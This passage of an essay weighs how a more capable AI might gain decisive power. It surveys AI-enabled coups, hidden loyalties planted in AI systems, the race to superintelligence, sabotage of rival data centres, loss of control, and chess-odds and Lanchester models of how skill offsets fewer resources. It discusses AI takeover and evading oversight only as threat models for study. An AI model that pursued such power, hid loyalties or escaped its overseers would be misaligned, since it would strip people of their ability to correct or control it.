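In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison, and squirrels are much faster than turtles but have no decisive advantage over them. Davis also thought that nobody understands what separates Einstein from an ordinary person well enough to predict how much further a machine could go.

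Rob Bensinger replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He wrote that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claim, unless "intelligence" just means a kind of power, in which case the claim is trivial. He thought "intelligence" was a good enough name for power that does not depend on physical strength or the details of one's surroundings. This meaning, like Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, leaves out money, armies and the authority of office.

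Bensinger's reply about the size of the gap is more persuasive. The advantages Bostrom had in mind are far larger than those that separate elephants from mice. Bostrom thought it physically possible for a machine to run at least a million times faster than a brain, and Bensinger worked out what this could mean for a small group of AI scientists with no other advantage:

| Time that passes for people | Intellectual progress at a million times human speed |
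|---|---|
| One hour | About 115 years |
| One day | About 2,700 years |
| Three months | About 250,000 years |

Davis wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time". Bensinger answered that the time saved is what makes a faster system dangerous, and that a person who travelled back a thousand years with any modern knowledge and technology she wanted could conceivably become one of the richest and most powerful people alive.

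The time traveller has an advantage over the AI scientists because her technology is already built. They would have to build theirs or get someone else to, and thinking faster wouldn't speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. Bensinger acknowledges that if a discovery required a giant particle accelerator, the resources to build one might matter more than speed of thought, and people would find it easier to monitor the system. He is close to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, but they disagree about how often important discoveries depend on large physical projects. A machine that could do centuries' worth of thinking between experiments would at least have plenty of time to look for experiments that need fewer resources.

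### Why institutions are hard to outthink

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that anyone should think of AI as a rival mind. They compare it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which they call "social technologies", meaning systematic ways of organising relations between people. Each helps people with limited minds to cope with a complicated world by simplifying it. For example, a buyer can learn what she needs to know about a product from its price, without a full account of how the manufacturer made it.

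Such simplifications leave things out, which benefits some people and harms others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good wheat with bad until it just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the rules looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause many such disputes, because large language models also compress information, in ways that nobody fully understands.

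Farrell and Shalizi mainly argue against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system could replace government officials and do the job better. They draw on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations, who stressed that officials have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". A system can find the best way to reach a given goal, but someone still has to decide how much one goal matters compared with another.

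If this argument is right, no amount of capability would make everyone accept a system's political decisions as correct, and people who disagreed would still have reason to resist. But governments have always made such decisions without being able to prove them right, and a system could do the same if it had the authority or force to impose them. The argument therefore casts more doubt on whether AI would end political conflict than on whether it could win a particular conflict.

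Farrell and Shalizi also explain why a large organisation is hard for anyone at the top to control. Senior Chinese officials have used economic growth figures to judge provincial administrators, who responded by manipulating the figures. Under Mao, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved. If AI systems wrote the reports, officials would have the same reasons to distort the documents those systems read. Repression makes the problem worse, because people who are afraid to protest leave little evidence for predicting the next protest.

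An AI better than people at everything would presumably be better at spotting false figures, but it could not read records that nobody kept, and people would have an incentive to hide things from it. Farrell and Shalizi add that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, whereas a good official learns something about the policy from a strange case. They expect this weakness to persist in any plausible descendant of today's systems. An AI better than people at everything would by definition not have this weakness, so this part of their case is a reason to doubt the premise. The point about missing information would apply even if the premise were true.

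Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. That would hinder a would-be dictator, human or machine, but it might also leave citizens in the position of the Chicago farmers, unable to explain what was harming them or say who was to blame.

### Office, ownership and legal standing

Much of what Patel contrasts with intelligence is itself a capability. Charm, coalition-building, timing and the nerve to take risks are all personal traits, so an AI better than people at everything would have them too. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He doubts that present training instills them, because it rewards systems for economically valuable work such as coding and may not teach them much about winning power. That doubt is reasonable for today's systems, but it doesn't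 apply to an AI already assumed to be better than people at everything.

Some power comes from office, wealth or legal standing rather than skill, so an AI could be better than people at everything and still lack it. Suppose the US president had an identical twin with exactly the same abilities. The twin could not sign a bill or order an air strike, because those powers come with the office. Two equally shrewd investors have very different amounts of influence if only one of them owns a bank. An AI would also have the right to sue or sign contracts only if the law recognised it.

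An AI system might acquire some of the other things that power depends on. Legislatures could give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, and a system that was very good at making money would then soon own a lot. Political office would be harder to get, because people usually want someone like themselves to represent them. Yet Farrell and Shalizi cite Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who reportedly said that AI would one day replace governments and that future institutions would be "machinic".

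A system could more easily act through people who already hold office. Thomas Wolsey ran much of England's government for Henry VIII for about fourteen years without being king. AI systems could gain similar influence through routine work. According to Farrell and Shalizi, a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. If staff relied on the answers, the agents would in effect be interpreting the strategy, despite holding no rank. Narayanan's view does not rule this out either. One participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* took him to expect a gradual path to systems that could run a whole company without human input.

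Wolsey's career also shows the weakness of borrowed power. He fell in 1529 after failing to get Henry VIII's marriage annulled, and he had no means of resisting. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people who keep the right to decide, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. But Henry could easily tell that Wolsey had failed, whereas someone who relies on a far more capable system may be no better placed to judge it than the eight-year-old in Cotra's analogy. They will also be reluctant to dismiss the system if every alternative adviser is worse.

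An AI's lack of official position would matter less if it could operate without human staff, as Kulveit and colleagues expect states to do. As long as it needed people, soldiers, engineers and officials could refuse to help. For this to work, they would have to recognise the danger and refuse together, even as the AI, being better than people at persuasion, gave each of them reasons to carry on.

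## The case that power goes to whoever holds the system

Human leaders depend on people who can refuse to help them. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the head of the KGB and several colleagues tried to seize power in Moscow. Their attempt collapsed within three days, partly because special-forces officers refused to storm the parliament building. If the plotters had commanded machines that followed every order, the officers' refusal would not have mattered.

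Some researchers think the main danger from a superior AI comes from the people who control it. They agree that such a system could win contests with people, but they expect it to do so on behalf of the company, government or faction that directs it. Sceptics point out that an AI has no office, army or legal authority of its own, but those who control it might already have all three.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

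*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes how power could go to whoever controls the AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can disobey, resign or warn others. AI systems that did the same jobs would remove this check, so a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power in an established democracy.

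A simple calculation shows how much human refusal can hinder a coup. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If obedient machines replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 59%. Real officers watch what others do, so their decisions are not independent, but the decisions of copies of one AI system would be even less so. If copies replaced all 20 commanders and always made the same choice, with a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obeyed would be 90%.

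Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Developers could give systems hidden loyalties, so that they behaved normally until the person they secretly served needed them. A few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for strategy, persuasion and weapons research.

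Rose Hadshar takes the argument further in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to convince the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but would not have to convince an AI workforce. Hidden loyalties could also spread, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and could pass a loyalty on to systems that the government or army later used.

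Hadshar thinks AI could also concentrate power without a coup. In her invented scenario, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development, and also supplies the council's advisers and security systems. When the president tries to block one of its mergers, economic models predict a collapse, and the attempt is quietly dropped. Citizens' own AI advisers, which mostly run on the merging companies' models, tell them the merger is in the national interest. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

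The scenario shows what concentrated power might look like, but not how likely it is. It depends on almost everyone relying on advice from the same few companies, and Hadshar accepts that strong competition could keep equally good systems available to many groups. She also expects powerful people to fight hard to keep their power. Even a group that captured one government would be far from controlling everything, since no government today makes all the world's important decisions.

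*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards against each risk factor. AI companies and governments could require systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Auditors could check systems for hidden loyalties. Companies could share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, and governments could buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

Systems that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers now provide. But they would have to judge which orders were lawful, and in a constitutional crisis two people may both claim to be president. A system that chose between them would itself be exercising power. Hadshar thinks most people in power have reason to support safeguards, since they could otherwise lose out to a rival. She also warns that those in authority might remove the safeguards once it became inconvenient to keep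 them.

### How capable the system would have to be

Replacing people's cooperation takes less capability than defeating humanity. A robotic police force, for example, could be worse than human officers at calming a frightened child or solving an unusual murder and still be able to arrest everyone at a demonstration.

The holder's position makes up for much of what the system lacks. A president who already commands the army needs an AI that will do what the troops might refuse to do, even if it can't outthink her generals. Similarly, a company's owner needs a system that can replace the staff who might leak documents to a regulator, even if it can't invent a new industry. Past coups suggest that a small number of AI replacements could be enough. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes sufficed because they persuaded other forces not to intervene.

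The exclusive-access route would require much more AI capability. Hadshar considers whether a group could have so much skilled AI labour that it could overpower a country, or even the rest of the world, through strategy and persuasion or by secretly building an army. She says this is even more like science fiction than an automated coup, although some people think a large enough jump in AI capability could make it possible.

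So a few people may be able to gain control over everyone else without an AI that is better than people at everything. This danger could arrive earlier than the one Bostrom describes, from systems nobody would call superintelligent. But those systems would have to work reliably in the physical world, or at least run the most important weapons and offices, and being good at office work doesn't guarantee that.

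### What citizens would have left to bargain with

Kulveit and colleagues fear that states and companies would neglect people they no longer needed. Drago and Laine make a similar argument about human self-interest in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their "powerful actors" are large organisations such as states and corporations, which they expect people to run for at least a while longer.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful actors have two selfish reasons to look after ordinary people: people bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten those actors' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that builds good schools gets more productive taxpayers, and a technology company that offers free meals keeps engineers who might otherwise leave. If AI did the work, neither the government nor the company would get much in return. Parents might still want human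 teachers, but the government would have less financial reason to pay for them.

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff with AI from the bottom up. A company would first hire fewer junior employees, then lay off the ones it had, and then replace their managers, until only the top executives remained. The people who decided on the cuts would be the last to go, and each round would leave fewer employees to resist the next. Drago and Laine speculate that a board might eventually find that AI ran the company better than the executives, and replace them too.

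The bargaining power that comes from threatening a government is harder to assess. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that were desperately poor in the 1970s and later each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers who fear a revolt buy support with public services, while rulers who feel safe keep the money.

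If that is right, rulers might treat economically useless citizens well as long as they feared them. Drago and Laine doubt this would last. They expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make uprisings hopeless. A ruler who had bought support could also go back to repression once the threat had passed. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but not enough.

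*The Intelligence Curse* compares Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but, as one reader of the forum version objected, two countries cannot establish much because they differ in many other ways. A better test would be to watch governments as their income changes. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when taxes on AI-driven companies push other countries towards the oil states' figures. Such a change would show that a government needed its citizens less, but not that it had begun to neglect them, since Norway relies heavily on oil without neglecting its citizens.

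*The Intelligence Curse* proposes protecting the world against AI catastrophes without centralising control, spreading AI widely and making institutions more democratic. It argues that institutions alone would not be stable, so it also calls for technology that keeps people economically useful. That would be hard with an AI better than people at everything, since a person working with it would add almost nothing. She could still benefit from owning a system that worked for her, but she would depend on the courts to protect her property, as someone living on dividends does.

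### The first country to build it

The same argument applies between countries. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three groups:

| Doctrine | What AI becomes | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence, perhaps within a few years | Whoever builds it first |
| Extinction | Superintelligence, perhaps within a few years | The AI, with people extinct or permanently powerless |
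| Replacement | A substitute for some or most human work | People and institutions, though perhaps far fewer of them |

According to the dominance doctrine, AI systems will take over AI research, which will make the leader's advantage grow faster and faster. The leader will then use its systems to develop new weapons, and could disarm its rivals and stop their AI projects by threats or by force. A government or company would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The doctrine also assumes that the people who build the system can control it, which Bostrom's definition doesn't require.

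Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what better technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

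Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In two or three years at ten times the usual speed, a country could gain a 20- to 30-year technological lead over a rival that made no progress. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

The Gulf War is good evidence that technology can decide a battle against a larger army, but weaker evidence that the winner then controls what happens. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. After the United States and its allies removed him in 2003, they spent years fighting an insurgency. Occupying a country takes a lot of soldiers, and voters at home object when those soldiers die. Aschenbrenner's argument can account for this, because he also expects robots to do the work of soldiers and police. If robots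 could replace a ruler's own reluctant troops, they could also make conquest easier.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines, sabotage its missiles and shoot down any it launched. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. That would still leave about three, and three nuclear warheads could devastate three cities. A country would need near-perfect defences, and great confidence in them, before it could safely ignore a rival's nuclear threats. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible, but his case relies on technology nobody has built.

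He wants democracies to win the race because he fears what a dictator could do with such a system. Obedient robots could police the population, AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty, and the ruler would no longer have to fear a coup or popular rebellion. He admits that anyone who held this power would find it hard not to use it. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a democracy would remain one after winning the race. They describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system, perhaps an engineer or hacker who has tampered with it, overrides the government. A US victory could therefore leave a few people inside the country in power.

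### Whether rivals would allow it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI, agree that a country might dominate the world if it alone had superintelligence. But they don't expect its rivals to wait for that to happen.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think other countries would feel threatened whether or not the country leading in AI could control its system. The leading country might use a system it controlled against them, and a system it couldn't control might threaten everyone. Either way, rivals would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

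A rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with its training, and then openly attack its computers. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still reach it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries already live under the threat of such sabotage and only need to recognise it. They suggest that governments make this standoff safer by agreeing which projects are unacceptable, allowing inspections and building large data centres far from cities.

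Their historical examples are less encouraging than they may seem. They point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, and both countries built their weapons. Stuxnet shows that a government may sabotage a weaker country's project, but attacking a nuclear power is much more dangerous.

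MAIM also depends on good timing. A country's approach to AI dominance might be easier to miss than a nuclear explosion. Going by Anthropic's figures, companies appear to be automating their research step by step, so a rival might not know when to act. It could act too early and start a conflict over a system that was no threat, or act too late, when the system might already be able to defend itself. A standoff could still work if fear of sabotage made governments more cautious, even if nobody knew exactly where the threshold was. How long rivals would have to respond also depends on how far ahead a country or company could get.

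If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, the country closest to superintelligence would become a target before it became dominant. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence but do not think it should last for decades.

### Whether the holders would keep command

The main disagreement is whether people can stay in command of a system that is better than they are at everything. Amadori and colleagues find that this question separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine. Both sides expect a superintelligence with the wrong goals to outmanoeuvre any attempt to control it, but they disagree about whether developers will learn to give it the right goals in time.

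Some argue that an AI's holders would stay in command because they would not need to overpower a system motivated to obey them. A billionaire can direct lawyers and engineers who are much better at their jobs than she would be, because they have reasons to serve her. Developers might be able to train a similar motive into an AI and copy it into millions of systems.

This answer holds only if training produces real obedience, not just the appearance of it during tests, and that obedience lasts as the system designs its successors. The holders would also need to notice if something went wrong and have time to fix it. Aschenbrenner accepts that controlling superhuman systems will be difficult, which is one reason he wants democracies to have a comfortable lead. They could then spend, say, six months on extra safety work at a critical moment. He thinks that with a lead of only two months, they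 would feel they had no time to spare.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how these forecasts have fared, Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner's proposal for the US government to take over the leading laboratories depends on AI staying controllable. Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for optimism. A government that won the race with a system it could not control would gain nothing from its lead.

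Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more pessimistic about AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement. If people let this process run at full speed, they write, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They reason that people would have to control the first step to control the later ones, and that today's safeguards are only partly reliable. Developers also could not safely learn by trial and error, because a single failure in the later stages might be irreversible. Since this claim is about a fast, unsupervised process, there is more hope of keeping control if developers move slowly and check each new system before using it to build the next.

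Competition makes a slow approach less likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that governments might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was defeat. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set the limit at three in a million. The overall risk also grows as more countries take such risks. If three countries each accepted an independent 20% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 49%.

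Aguirre thinks control would fail even if the system were loyal, because people would be too slow to follow what it did. If he is right, they would also have no independent way to tell whether it was still loyal.

Rulers have faced a version of this problem with human soldiers. Medieval sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite troops called mamluks, partly because the boys had no local families or allies to compete for their loyalty. In 1250, mamluks who had served one sultan killed his son and heir, and they soon ruled Egypt themselves. They had human ambitions, which a well-trained AI might lack. But their masters had also tried to create loyalty by choosing the soldiers and controlling how they grew up, and that loyalty did not pass to the sultan's heir.

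Using AI to take power could also make the AI harder to control. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. By doing without the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help, the plotters would also lose people who could help them shut down a disobedient system. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand power back to the plotters, this would be some evidence that developers had learned to control such systems.

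Both answers could be right at different times. A system that could replace police officers and clerks, but was worse than people at strategy and deception, might be easy enough to control that its holders could use it against everyone else. They might later lose control of a system that was better than people at everything. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that its scenario seems to assume AI will stop improving after it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. Holders who wanted to stay in charge would have a reason to stop improving it at that point, but they would also have to prevent their rivals from going further.

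## How far skill can make up for fewer resources

A superior AI directed by a government might have an army from the start, but one acting on its own, or for a handful of people, would start with very little. It would run on computers in someone else's building, and its opponents would own nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons. People who expect a decisive advantage think the system's skill would make up for this, and people who think power depends on more than capability doubt it. They disagree partly about how much skill it takes to replace a given amount of resources.

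Chess provides some of the best measurements of how far skill can make up for fewer resources. The stronger player can give odds by starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. This reduces that player's resources without changing either player's skill, and an experimenter can then count the wins.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. Two players with the same rating should each score half the game points. A player rated 400 higher should score about ten times as many game points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 higher about 100 times as many. The international chess federation, FIDE, usually requires a rating of 2400 for the title of International Master, and it requires 2500 for grandmaster. The best human players are rated a little above 2800.

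In 2023, titotal, an amateur chess player with an estimated rating of 1100, played games against the chess program Stockfish, whose rating is estimated at 3549. With equal pieces, a gap that large gives the weaker player about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won about nine games in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before the amateur got a draw, and the amateur needed roughly 30 more games to get a win. Stockfish won every game it started without a knight.

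The amateur's main tactic was to trade pieces. Players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. A player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If both sides trade off all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left for setting traps. An extra rook helped much less because it usually sits in a corner until late in the game. By the time the amateur could use it, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

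titotal concluded that there will always be some shortage of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, so it isn't obvious that a clever AI would beat a much better-equipped humanity. By the same reasoning, Lee's idea of using other AI systems against a rogue one could work even if they were less intelligent. The post also acknowledged that chess cannot tell us what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict.

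Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. It chooses moves assuming that its opponent will find the best reply, so it gives no credit to a trap that a perfect player would see through. Its developers had also tuned it for normal games, in which both sides start with a queen. Human experts handle a missing queen differently. Readers gave the example of Aman Hambleton, a grandmaster far weaker than Stockfish, who reached a rating of 2100 on a chess website while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He complicated the position, refused trades and waited for his opponents to run short of time.

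### Engines trained to play with fewer pieces

The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, have since tested this objection by building versions for handicap play. Early versions were modest, and Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated that the engine performed at about 1800 without its queen on the chess site Lichess, where ratings generally run higher than FIDE's. The developers then retrained the engine's neural network by having it play games a knight down against another engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*).

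They also changed how the engine searches for moves, after noticing something strange. A chess engine normally plays better the more positions it examines, but with a large handicap, too much searching made it play worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this by having the engine play a fixed opponent without its queen:

| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
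|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

An ordinary chess engine searches both sides' moves in ever greater depth, so it plans against an ever stronger opponent. Without a queen, it has no good moves against such an opponent, and it stops setting traps that would work on a person. Joshi's version keeps searching its own moves in depth but stops refining its prediction of the opponent's replies after a brief search, so it plans for those replies, including the mistakes. This added about 150 rating points against people online.

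These changes turned heavy defeats into wins against some of the world's best players. In the table below, a draw counts as half a point for each side. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, while a classical game can last for hours.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Speed | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, 2024 | Blitz | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
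| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Classical | 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | Blitz | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Classical | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Blitz | 14–20 |

Navara played the engine before the retraining. Lenderman played it afterwards, with more time to think than Navara had, and still lost heavily. Marcogio9 reports that an older engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters at the same handicap.

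Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, expected the extra rook to help him more than it did. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap engines on his home computers, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that the engine succeeded partly because it avoids even trades, since being behind by nine pieces to eight is better than by five to four. The amateur used the opposite tactic against Stockfish.

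### Jerusalem and the queen-for-knight challenge

The most careful test took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players faced the chess engine Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and won prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. It started 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5.

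Leela therefore scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating, the rating a human player would need to expect that score, was about 2321. Against the titled players it was 2417. Kaufman estimates that at classical speed a player would need a rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. The rook estimate is based on a reasonable number of games, but the knight estimate has much less support because Leela played only two games at that handicap in Jerusalem, winning both.

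The people who beat Leela had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores the accuracy of each player's moves by comparing them with a strong engine's choices, and nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%. Some players reached 90% to 92% and still lost. The winners usually simplified the position until their extra material decided the game. Leela kept the position complicated until the losers overlooked something, though they seldom made one obvious blunder.

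In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat the chess engine Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed players one extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, outscored Leela, 20 points to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25–32.

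Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He later said that practising against a version of Leela that plays without its queen had helped. He could learn from his defeats because each new game started from the same position, with all his pieces, but people who lost a conflict with an AI might not get another chance.

### What training and thinking time changed

Training an engine to play at a handicap greatly raises the rating a person needs to break even. An amateur rated 1100 who started with an extra queen easily beat Stockfish, but Leela Chess Zero reports that a person with the same advantage against its trained engine needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even in blitz. Part of that difference comes from the speed of the games. If slower games are worth 600 rating points to the person, the break-even rating would fall from about 2400 to about 1800. A player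 rated 1100 would then score about 2%, instead of winning nine games in ten. This estimate is rough, but even if it is far off, the original experiment would still seem to greatly overstate people's chances.

So the failure of a system not trained for unequal contests doesn't show what a better-prepared system could do. An AI better than people at everything would, by definition, be better than Hambleton at exploiting people's mistakes. Kaufman also expects handicap engines to keep improving faster than ordinary chess engines, so today's break-even ratings probably understate what is possible.

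Extra time helped people a great deal. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against players in the world's top 50, but 2321 at classical speed in Jerusalem. A difference of 588 points multiplies the odds by about 30. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so only the people benefited from the slower games. However, the Jerusalem players had much lower ratings, averaging 2166 against 2714 for the blitz opponents, and many were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings suggested. If so, Leela's classical performance was higher than 2321, and the effect of time was smaller than 588 points.

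Other matches also suggest the effect is large. Kaufman and Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, discuss two of them in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). With an extra knight and plenty of time, Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. That same week, Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine blitz games with the same advantage and won none. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggested that Nakamura's match with an extra knight would have been about even at ten minutes a game plus five seconds a move.

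Some chess programmers therefore discount the blitz results. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that people make careless errors at such speeds, so the games prove nothing. Kaufman replied that one could subtract several hundred points from Leela's rating to estimate its strength in long games. Both could be right about a real conflict with an AI. Blitz is a poor test of what people can do with time to think, but a fast system might not give them that time. A chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move, so none of these matches measures the advantage of an AI that could act hundreds of times while a committee prepared for a meeting.

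### When numbers count for more than skill

Military theorists have their own way of comparing skill with resources. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov independently worked out equations for how two armies wear each other down. Suppose *A* soldiers fight *B* soldiers, and each soldier disables enemies at a rate of *α* on the first side and *β* on the second. If everyone can fire at everyone else, each army shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other:

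d*A*/d*t* = −*βB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

The quantity *αA*<sup>2</sup> − *βB*<sup>2</sup> then stays the same throughout the battle, so the first army wins if *αA*<sup>2</sup> is larger than *βB*<sup>2</sup>. This is Lanchester's square law. The numbers are squared because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more soldiers. An army outnumbered ten to one would therefore need soldiers 100 times as effective.

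The linear law applies when soldiers can fight only one opponent at a time, as in a narrow pass or a battle with spears. The first army then wins if *αA* is larger than *βB*, and the smaller force's soldiers need to be only ten times as effective. The earlier formula for repeated contests over resources treats skill the same way.

Which army wins can depend on which law applies. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 10,000, and each of the 1,000 is 50 times as effective as an enemy soldier. Under the linear law, the smaller army wins and loses only 200 soldiers. Under the square law, the smaller army loses every soldier, and the larger army has about 7,100 left.

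A smaller army can improve its position by dividing the enemy. If the 1,000 soldiers could fight the 10,000 in ten separate groups of 1,000, one after another, then under the square law they would need to be just over ten times as effective, not 100 times. Winning over enemy soldiers works even better. If half of the larger army changed sides, the battle would be 6,000 against 5,000, and the side that started smaller would need no advantage in skill.

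These equations only model attrition. They don't cover nuclear weapons, and the ratio of the two sides' numbers has been a poor guide to who won historical battles. But they show why the outcome depends so much on whether people act together. An AI that broke into companies' computers one at a time, without the victims warning one another, would face something like the linear law, or conditions even more favorable to it. If governments noticed the attack and responded together, the square law would apply. People might also lose their advantage in numbers if a system could run as many copies as Karnofsky expects.

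### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

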